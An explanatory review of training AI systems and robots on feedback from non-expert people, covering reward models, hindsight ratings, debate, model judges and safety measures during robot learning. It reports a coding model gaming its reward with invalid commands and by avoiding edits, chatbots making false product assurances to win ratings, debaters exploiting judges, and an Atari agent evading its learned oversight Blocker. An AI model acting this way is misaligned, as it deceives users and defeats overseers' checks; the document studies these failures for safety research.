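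The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. But it lacked information about quality that the hearts did not contain. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, since people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have corrected these faults.

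### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers' reactions to suggested code have given better results. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature of the coding tool Cursor that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the program has to learn when to suggest nothing.

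In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. The program therefore scores highest by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and ignored fewer. The trained version got better at suggesting changes that programmers wanted to make, which they can judge well. The figures do not measure whether the accepted code contained fewer mistakes.

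The same company applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of success than a heart, because programmers have to work with the code afterwards.

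Composer also learned two ways to avoid low scores. It has to issue commands in a fixed format to act on a user's files. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

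Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, since every failed trick amounts to a bug report. The two tricks they describe only partly support this. The engineers found the second by monitoring how often the model edited code, a measurement separate from its reward. Users can notice and complain when a model avoids work, but they are much less likely to notice a security hole in code that seems to run perfectly. An edit with such a hole can stay in place and earn the same reward as a sound one.

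## Ways to help non-experts judge better

The simplest remedy for a hasty judgment is to ask for it later, when the critic knows what happened. For example, a programmer who keeps code with a security hole would rate it very differently after somebody had broken in.

### Asking after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why early ratings reward a chatbot for making promises. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot right after talking to it has not yet used what she bought, so her rating depends on her expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced.

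Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's list does not give the resolution of the only one in stock. A suitable television is worth 1 point to her and an unsuitable one −1. If she thinks the chance that it is suitable is p, she expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If 30% of such televisions are 8K and the chatbot tells her so, she expects a purchase to be worth −0.4 points and doesn't buy. If it instead assures her that this one is 8K and she is 95% convinced, she expects 0.9 points, buys it and rates the chatbot highly. The purchase is still worth −0.4 points on average, but training on her rating makes the chatbot more likely to give the false assurance.

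Liang and colleagues replace her p with a probability that the chatbot cannot influence. A second language model, the *world model*, simulates how the purchase turns out, and the critic rates the conversation only after learning the result. The world model can be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because that doesn't improve the simulated television.

In one study, researchers trained small chatbots on about 10,000 comparisons, with a larger language model playing the customers and critics. When the chatbots were trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their decisions fell below zero. One of these chatbots claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained on ratings given in hindsight correctly said that none did.

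Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, giving each person one of ten shopping tasks. A decision scored −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price among all suitable options divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
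|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings could not have known that one was leading customers into bad purchases.

However, the shop was an easy case. People chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers, and a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. No such table exists for a diet or a course of treatment, and a world model with the same errors as the chatbot will wrongly predict that its bad advice works. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but it can take years, and by then other causes will have affected the result. Hindsight can also miss some mistakes.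 Customers who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

### Breaking one verdict into several

A critic who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. An expert preferred the second of two answers, noting that the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Almost anyone can look for a name or count characters, but the expert had to decide which points to check.

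Such lists can also improve model judges. Wang and colleagues turned experts' written reasons into lists of three to seven points, then trained a model to compare answers and explain its choice. They multiplied its score for the verdict by its score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with none of the experts' reasons scored zero. On two standard tests, these judges scored about five percentage points higher on average than judges trained on verdicts alone.

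Checklists can create problems of their own. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), inexperienced reviewers had ten minutes per court case to mark each legal requirement as satisfied or not. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on such cases. Some reviewers also saw an AI program's recommendations. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could approve a requirement without having looked at it.

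Small errors also add up over a long list. Suppose the householder checks ten things about every shelf of cups, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one alarm is enough to reject a shelf, she will reject about 40% of the good ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Splitting the work helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists checked reports one claim at a time and still missed many errors. Some faults also come from how the parts fit together. For example, every cup in a cupboard may be upright and undamaged, but the door won't close because the cups stand too far forward.

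A test that the critic can run is the most useful kind of checklist, because she doesn't have to understand how it works. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrongly accepted a faulty program that someone who had never programmed could have rejected by running the supplied tests. An expert has to write such tests only once for any number of non-experts to use, but the tests won't detect faults the expert didn't think of.

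### One assistant, or two on opposite sides

A layperson often misses a fault because she doesn't know where to look. A machine assistant could point her to the back of a tool's handle, for example, where she can see a crack for herself. Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models should help evaluators by criticising the models' own answers.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable programs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker program decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would give the opponent something to attack. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that this works only if the judge generally finds true arguments more persuasive than false ones.

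The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people discuss difficult questions with a language model, and the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who continued past one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model.

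A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can be more accurate than either alone, even if the person never finds a mistake by examining the model's arguments. If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the rest right, together they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person raises accuracy by only one point, to 96%.

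*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly uneven start for debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages that they could not read in full. A year later, Michael and colleagues showed a text to the debaters but hid it from the judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

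Recchia and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which people see a model's real answer and know that it is usually right. They gave 192 online participants questions with two possible answers, of which GPT-4 got 75% right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. An overall improvement is hard to achieve because a nine-point gain on the quarter of questions that the model gets wrong is cancelled by a three-point drop on the rest.

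In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. Half also received research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect an answer to be right may notice whatever supports it, so more time and information do not necessarily correct their mistakes.

The best recent evidence for debate comes from five experiments by Carro and colleagues, with 507 people in all. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

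The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among judges with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. But the debate group started below 50%. If the debates had only confused people until they guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Random guessing would not have raised accuracy in the single-adviser group, which started above 50%. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

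Developers can also use debate to produce the reward itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it before scoring the answer. Carro and colleagues cite two other training experiments from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a program earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Wells and colleagues found that debate made a model more accurate at mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

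### When the assistant is wrong

An assistant's mistakes do the most harm when it is persuasive. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When a stronger model played the adviser, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually improved on both when the people were better than the AI, but people usually made the results worse when the AI was better. A lay critic with an expert assistant is in the second situation, so she might be more accurate if she simply copied the assistant, though she would then no longer be checking anything.

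An assistant's help is less risky when the non-expert can check it. If it warns of a crack behind a cup's handle, she can turn the cup round and look, losing only a few seconds if the warning is false. If it warns that the glaze will not survive hot coffee, she has to trust the warning and may reject a good cup. When the assistant reports no fault, she also can't easily tell whether the cup is sound or the assistant missed something.

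An assistant also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the program it checks. If 10% of the arm's placements are faulty, an independent assistant that misses one fault in ten leaves 1% of all placements faulty and unflagged. If the assistant is instead a copy of the model that controls the arm and cannot recognise any of those faults, all 10% go unflagged.

### Replacing the lay critic

If an assistant knows much more than the critic, it may be better to let the assistant judge alone. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people did after reading one. Reading a debate raised its accuracy to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although this may be due to chance. On these topics, replacing the people with language models would have improved the verdicts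 far more than debate did.

Different models may share the same faults. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had language models decide whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet the general models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. These figures imply that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both differed from the labels on more than a fifth of the summaries. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than a tenth, so asking the second model adds little protection.

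A smaller model built for the task can do better than a larger general one. One trained to check summaries had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while the best general model reached 0.50. Gehrmann also tested a three-year-old program for rating translations. It picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, however, it was right only 59% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 77% of the time.

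A model can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In Wang and colleagues' example, OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same advertisements as the expert but gave none of the expert's four reasons, and praised the emojis instead. Across 19 models, even the best recovered only about 40% of the reasons people had given. That figure may somewhat understate the models' ability, because each could list only five reasons, and some of those may have been real faults that the people missed. But if a judge rewards emojis, a program trained on its verdicts can easily score well by adding them.

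One compromise is to have a model judge the easy cases and people judge the hard ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking model was more accurate when it was more confident, so people could concentrate on the cases where its confidence was low. This saves effort, but nobody reviews the model's confident mistakes.

Work is hardest to hand over when nobody can measure its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a language model, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the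 time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

Baig and colleagues found two causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

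The researchers' 77% covers only selected judgements, so it does not mean that experts are generally good at this. Without any selection, their agreement was 53% before discussion, and discussion alone did not improve it. It rose to 68% when only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion were counted, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also selected pairs with a large gap in score. The test also measures agreement with experts' opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

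Models do much better when they can test their ideas with experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, another program ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the expert could plausibly have needed only 1.15 times as much as the model. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, but the contrast suggests that a model is a safer replacement for a critic when its judgments can be checked against something other than opinion.

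A few experts can also replace many lay critics, but expert time is expensive and may be better spent checking samples. If an expert examines 100 randomly chosen approvals and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all approvals are faulty. If 3% were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that she would recognise every fault in the sample.

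### Better views of physical work

The debate experiments all used written arguments, and nobody in them could settle the question by picking up an object. In the kitchen, the householder can see whether a cup is cracked by turning it, which is more direct than having two programs argue about it. When she cannot judge, she usually lacks a view or a measurement. Thick white lines in the picture were enough to show that a simulated hand only appeared to hold an object, and a slow replay from the camera in the gripper could likewise show her the back of every cup.

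It also helps to ask her later, because many faults on a shelf show within a day. She could shut the cupboard door hard, leave the cups overnight and give her verdict in the morning. With a short checklist, she would remember to check things she might otherwise forget, such as whether the handles are intact and the door closes. An assistant could search hours of recordings for the few seconds worth watching, and she could then decide for herself whether the gripper had knocked the cup.

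A sensor can record how hard a robot's gripper squeezes over time, which a camera can't show, and a graph of the force would show a dangerous squeeze as a peak. A non-expert who can't steer the robot arm could still read the graph if someone who knows how much force a handle can bear has marked the limit on it.

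## Safety while a machine is still learning

The householder can see a dangerous squeeze on a graph of the gripper's force only after it has happened. By then the gripper may have broken a cup or injured a child's fingers. Pressing "bad" would make another injury less likely but would not undo the first. Checklists, assistants and later verdicts can all make her criticism more accurate, but they cannot make it early enough to prevent the harm.

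### Why blame comes too late

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, described the problem for *model-free* programs, which learn which actions pay off without learning to predict what those actions will do. Unless such a program starts with relevant knowledge, it will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. The reasoning has three steps:

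1. A program that learns only from blame changes its policy only in response to what it has already done.
2. Until somebody blames it for a harmful action, it has no reason to rate that action below the others.
3. If it keeps exploring, it will therefore take the harmful action sooner or later, and its learning rule cannot prevent the first time.

The second step is the weakest because blame can carry over from one action to another. If the householder scolds the arm for swinging a wooden spoon close to her face, it may become less likely to swing a knife there. Whether it does depends on how the program represents spoons and knives, which she can't see and engineers can't easily guarantee. The third step depends on how rare the action is. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, the chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

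Criticism can even make the first harm happen sooner. When a trainer using TAMER marks down a robot arm's clumsy grip, the arm tries another, which may be a dangerous one that nobody has criticised yet.

Penalising a program once may not be enough to stop it from repeating a dangerous action. Saunders and colleagues had a program play the table-tennis game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe whenever its paddle went near the bottom of the screen. They made the penalty larger than anything the program could earn in a game, yet it never completely stopped moving the paddle there. They attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which further training overwrites what a program learned earlier. Even after one program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

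### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot that drops a sock loses a few seconds, but it cannot undo a burn or a smashed heirloom by trying again.

The same command can be harmless or damaging. If a robot is holding a cup a centimetre above a shelf, opening the gripper only makes a noise, but over a tiled floor it breaks the cup. Engineers therefore can't divide a robot's actions into safe and dangerous ones without considering the situation.

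Ordinary reward handles this badly because it lets gains pay for losses. Suppose that the arm could follow one of three policies, earning one point for each cup on the shelf and losing ten for each cup it breaks:

| Policy | Cups shelved per hour | Cups broken per hour | Score with a penalty of 10 | Score with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 0.01 | 29.9 | 29 |
| Quick | 60 | 0.2 | 58 | 40 |
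| Reckless | 80 | 2 | 60 | −120 |

The reckless policy scores best with a penalty of 10, and the quick policy with a penalty of 100. The careful policy scores best only once the penalty reaches about 158. The designer has to find that threshold by trial, and it changes whenever the arm gets faster.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps harm in a separate account. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and the program looks for the policy that

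maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E means the average over many attempts and d is the most cost that the designer will accept. If the limit is 0.05 broken cups per hour, only the careful policy qualifies, however many more cups the others could shelve.

This states the aim more clearly, but it doesn't by itself protect anyone during learning. Because the limit applies to an average, a d of 0.01 injuries per attempt permits about 12 injuries over 1,200 attempts, the number one robot needed to learn to fold a T-shirt with its collar up. For injuries, a designer would want d to be zero. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. It counts every unsafe situation as a cost of one and requires an expected cost of zero. But the program can stay within the limit only as well as it can estimate the cost, and if it has to estimate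 the cost from its own accidents, it must have accidents before it can learn to avoid them.

### Who can say what counts as harm

The householder decides how much she would mind losing a particular mug, and she can see when one has broken. But she probably doesn't know how much force the arm's wrist can take, or how hard a gripper can press on a finger before injuring it.

Bahety and colleagues' list of unsafe outcomes shows what engineers contribute. It covers collisions of the robot's arm or base, joints at the end of their range, excessive force, a lost grip and dropped objects. An engineer could write this list without meeting the householder, but would not know that the blue mug belonged to her grandmother, so a complete account of the possible harms needs both of them.

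Saunders and colleagues used a person's judgement instead of a list. The person watches the machine and blocks actions she considers unacceptable under any circumstances, and her decisions define what counts as a catastrophe. This suits people who can recognise a disaster but could not write a definition. Its weakness is that it covers only the dangers that come up while she is watching.

Neither the householder nor the engineer can see an *expected* cost just by looking, because it also depends on how likely the harm is.

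### What 99%, 0.7 seconds and 300 trials mean

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives an example of how mistakes add up. If a robot acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of them may be harmless, but if one in 1,000 injures somebody, there will be an injury every ten days on average. To make only one mistake a day, the robot would have to be 99.99% reliable.

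A person who is ready to press a stop button also needs time to react. If she takes 0.7 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 0.7 metres before the signal reaches it. That is more than the depth of most kitchen worktops, and the arm still has to brake. At a tenth of the speed, it would travel only seven centimetres before the signal arrived. The 0.7 seconds is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one, because the person watching in the Pong experiment needed an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation.

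Suppose the arm has put knives in a drawer 300 times without hurting anyone. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of 300 harmless trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The householder can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 harmless trials.

A limited number of tests can't show that a device for detecting trouble will never miss any. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a simulated robot stalls. It caught all 208 failures, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2%.

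These figures apply only if the policy stays the same throughout. A program that is still learning may behave differently after each round of criticism, so 300 harmless trials with last week's policy are weaker evidence that today's policy is safe.

### Practice in simulation

The most obvious safeguard is to let the program make its worst mistakes in simulation, where they hurt nobody. A simulated robot arm can break 10,000 cups overnight, and engineers can then copy the trained policy to a real arm.

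In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of robots learning to work with people. Developers often trained the robot in simulation first, sometimes with artificial feedback, and then used real people's feedback to adjust a policy that already worked. People therefore usually encounter the robot after its most erratic stage. Coroiu and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone was not enough to produce a good policy.

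Success in simulation does not guarantee success on a real table. Two of the three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested could move a T-shaped block into place in simulation but failed with real robots. The simulator had behaved the same way every time, whereas friction, contact and the movements of objects vary between real trials and between robots. Here the robots only failed to position the block, but if a real gripper held a kettle less firmly than the simulated one did, somebody could be scalded.

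Simulation is weakest where people are involved. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible for many tasks to simulate people accurately, particularly how they change their behaviour in response to a machine. Safety matters most in these tasks. A simulated kitchen contains only the hazards its designers thought of, and if no simulated child ever runs under the arm, the arm will not learn there to stop for one.

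### Limits on speed, force and space

A hard limit restricts what the machine can do, whatever action its policy selects. Xiao and colleagues confined their robots to a region and a range of movements sufficient for the task. If a robot went outside them, the attempt counted as a failure and the system returned the robot to its starting position.

The grippers also closed with limited force, so they stopped when an object resisted. If a pin missed its hole, the gripper stalled instead of damaging the pin, the fixture or itself. A gripper that closes to a fixed width may push harder and harder if something is in the way. The limit mattered because eight robots were working unattended.

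HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), has a similar safeguard beneath the learning program. For tasks with contact, a controller makes the arm behave as if a spring were pulling it towards its target position, and limits how far the target can move ahead of the arm. For example, if the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most one centimetre ahead, then even when the program chooses badly, the arm's steady push is at most 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour.

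Speed limits give a person more time to react and reduce the energy of a collision, which is ½mv² for a moving mass m at speed v. If five kilograms of the arm move at one metre per second, the energy is 2.5 joules. At a quarter of that speed, it is about 0.16 joules, one sixteenth as much.

Such limits work from the first movement and don't depend on anyone watching. They also still apply when the policy changes, so they avoid the problem with counting harmless trials. An engineer has to set them, but the householder can use the machine without understanding them.

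Limits on a robot's force and speed cannot prevent harm that takes little of either. An arm can gently tip a pan of hot oil, or slowly put a bottle of bleach among the drinks. Some useful tasks also need dangerous forces. Pushing a plug into a tight socket, for example, may take enough force to hurt a finger caught between them, so engineers can make the limits only so strict before the robot can no longer do its job.

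### Safety estimates that veto actions

A learned veto can take account of the situation, which a fixed limit does not. In SafeMimic, a wheeled robot with an arm watches a person do a household task once, such as putting an object in the fridge. The system divides the video into stages, and the robot tries to reproduce each stage with its own body. Before it moves, the system checks the options:

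1. It proposes several movements close to the one that the person made.
2. For each kind of failure, a separate program estimates the probability that the movement will cause it. The highest of these estimates becomes the movement's risk.
3. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest risk, provided that this is below a threshold.
4. If every movement is too risky, the robot reverses its last movement and tries another way. If this keeps failing, it goes back and takes hold of the object differently.

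Suppose that one way of moving a cup has a 2% risk of collision, a 1% risk of a drop and a 30% risk of excessive force, while another has risks of 3%, 4% and 2%. The system rates each movement by its highest risk, 30% for the first and 4% for the second, so it chooses the second. This is a simplification, because if the second movement's three risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 9%.

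Bahety and colleagues trained these estimates in simulation because training on a real robot would have required the accidents the estimates were supposed to prevent. They used three-dimensional measurements of the scene instead of colour images because the measurements differ less between simulation and reality.

They then tested the robot on seven tasks, with five attempts at each, while a person counted unsafe actions. When the robot explored without the safety estimates, 14.2% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 0.6% when it used them. On every task, it completed all the stages in at least 40% of attempts, and on its best tasks it did so every time. When it copied the person's movements without exploring, it never completed a whole task.

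This is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 unsafe actions in 10,000 movements. The veto also sometimes rejected safe movements, so the robot did better without it at some stages when it was copying the person directly. Reversing a movement can close a drawer the robot has just opened, but it can't restore a dropped object. The estimates also cover only the kinds of failure that the engineers listed in advance, which include excessive force but not putting the bleach among the drinks.

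### A person who can block the program

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues added a human veto to three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the program play, with each game slowed down so that they could keep up. Whenever the program was about to make a catastrophic move, the person watching replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a second program, the *Blocker*, had learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the human, with the game running at full speed.

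Losing a life in a game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events would count as catastrophes. The program was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner.

Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Blocking worked where penalties alone had failed because the Blocker stayed active throughout training, so it didn't matter if the program forgot which moves were bad.

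Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment, the program could repeat the easy first level and collect more points than it could earn on the second, so the scoring rewarded it for getting past the Blocker. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the program learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote. This situation was unlike the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight.

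The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 training examples and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, one fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but not to zero. A learned veto can therefore have the same weakness as a reward model. If it fails to block a harmful action that earns reward, a program that keeps searching may find that action.

The experiment is somewhat encouraging for untrained supervisors, because the people watching needed no skill at the games. They only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and choose a move that averted it. But Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and often the decisive mistake comes much earlier. A player about to lose a point in Pong may have made that mistake hundreds of frames before. By the time the householder sees a heavy pan slipping, it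 may be too late to correct the poor grip that caused it.

Human oversight was also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time that a person has to watch as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × examples of catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. But once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The safer a program is, the longer it takes to collect the examples needed to train its safeguard. For a game in which dangerous ledges were spread over many rooms, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tried to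 reduce this labour by adding a program that learns to predict the results of actions.

### Taking over a real robot

With real robots, the person usually does more than block a movement. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the arm and takes over when it is stuck or about to reach a situation from which it can't recover. The operator steers it with a *3D mouse*, a knob that moves the gripper in any direction. The system learns from these corrections, so the operator takes over less and less.

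Luo and colleagues trained robots to assemble parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard. The robots succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on nearly every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training, and the share of time under human control fell to zero. Robots trained without live corrections but with ten times as many demonstrations succeeded in only 48% of trials at inserting a memory card and 0% at assembling the dashboard. The computer started up after a robot had assembled the parts on its motherboard, which is good evidence that the robot had not damaged these delicate components.

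This approach does not suit fast movements. One robot learned to knock a block out of a wooden tower with a whip. The researchers considered live corrections impractical for this task, so they gave the program 30 expert demonstrations instead. Failure was safe because at worst the tower would fall, but live corrections would be just as impractical for a fast movement near somebody's head.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to teach a robot what to avoid. When the operator takes over, the system stores the operator's movement and the one the policy had proposed as a comparison. Training then moves the policy towards the operator's movement and away from its own proposal. The effect is strongest when the operator's choice still looks better than the policy's.

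In one task, a robot had to press a bell from above, because touching it from the side could tip it over. When trained without such comparisons, the robot tended to rush towards the bell and move sideways close to it. The reward counted only whether the bell had been pressed, so it did not favour the safer approach. When the comparisons were used, they influenced the robot mainly near the bell, where the direction of approach was critical.

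After training, Mo and colleagues' robot succeeded in 100% of trials at pressing the bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. Their version of HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16%. The last two figures are far below Luo and colleagues' results with HIL-SERL on other tasks, so the method's success evidently depends on the task, the equipment or the operator. Both studies mainly measured whether the robot completed the task, not how often it endangered anything along the way.

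### Fatigue and the cost of constant watching

Liu and colleagues point out that human operators get tired, react at uneven speeds and are expensive. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, add that current systems need a skilled operator to watch the training continuously. In their tests of HIL-SERL on five tasks, the rate of human intervention averaged 54%, and for folding a towel it was 77%.

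Their alternative automates most of the help. At intervals, a program lets the policy continue, guides the arm back towards a demonstrated path or runs a prepared routine. It sometimes withholds help to test whether the policy can manage alone. With this system, the human intervention rate fell to 0.77% and the average success rate rose from 84% to 90%.

This greatly reduces how much a person has to steer, but it doesn't reduce watching by as much. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a final safety measure, which works only if somebody notices the danger. If 0.77% refers to time, the person acts for about 28 seconds in an hour and has to stay alert for the rest of it. Watching a robot that nearly always behaves well is dull, and people are likely to look away. Better automation can therefore make the human safeguard less dependable as well as less necessary.

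The effort of supervising a robot also depends on how long it needs to practise. An engineer can watch a factory robot for the two hours it takes to learn to insert a memory card. The robot that learned to tidy up socks practised for 20 to 30 hours, and few householders would watch a robot for that long, ready to press a stop button.

### What an untrained supervisor can contribute

The defences make very different demands on the person in the room:

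| Defence | What it requires of the supervisor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in simulation | Nothing, since engineers do it beforehand | Hazards that the simulation lacks |
| Hard limits | Nothing, once engineers have set them | Harm that takes little speed or force |
| Learned veto | No skill at steering | Failures that the engineers did not list, and wrong estimates |
| Stop button | Constant attention and the ability to recognise danger | Harm that happens too fast or has an earlier cause |
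| Taking over the controls | Constant attention and skill at steering | The same, as well as steering mistakes |

SafeMimic comes closest to a method a householder could use. Three people each demonstrated their own way of putting an object on a shelf, and the robot learned from all of them. They needed to know how to do the task by hand, but not how to operate the robot. Engineers still had to prepare the safety estimates.

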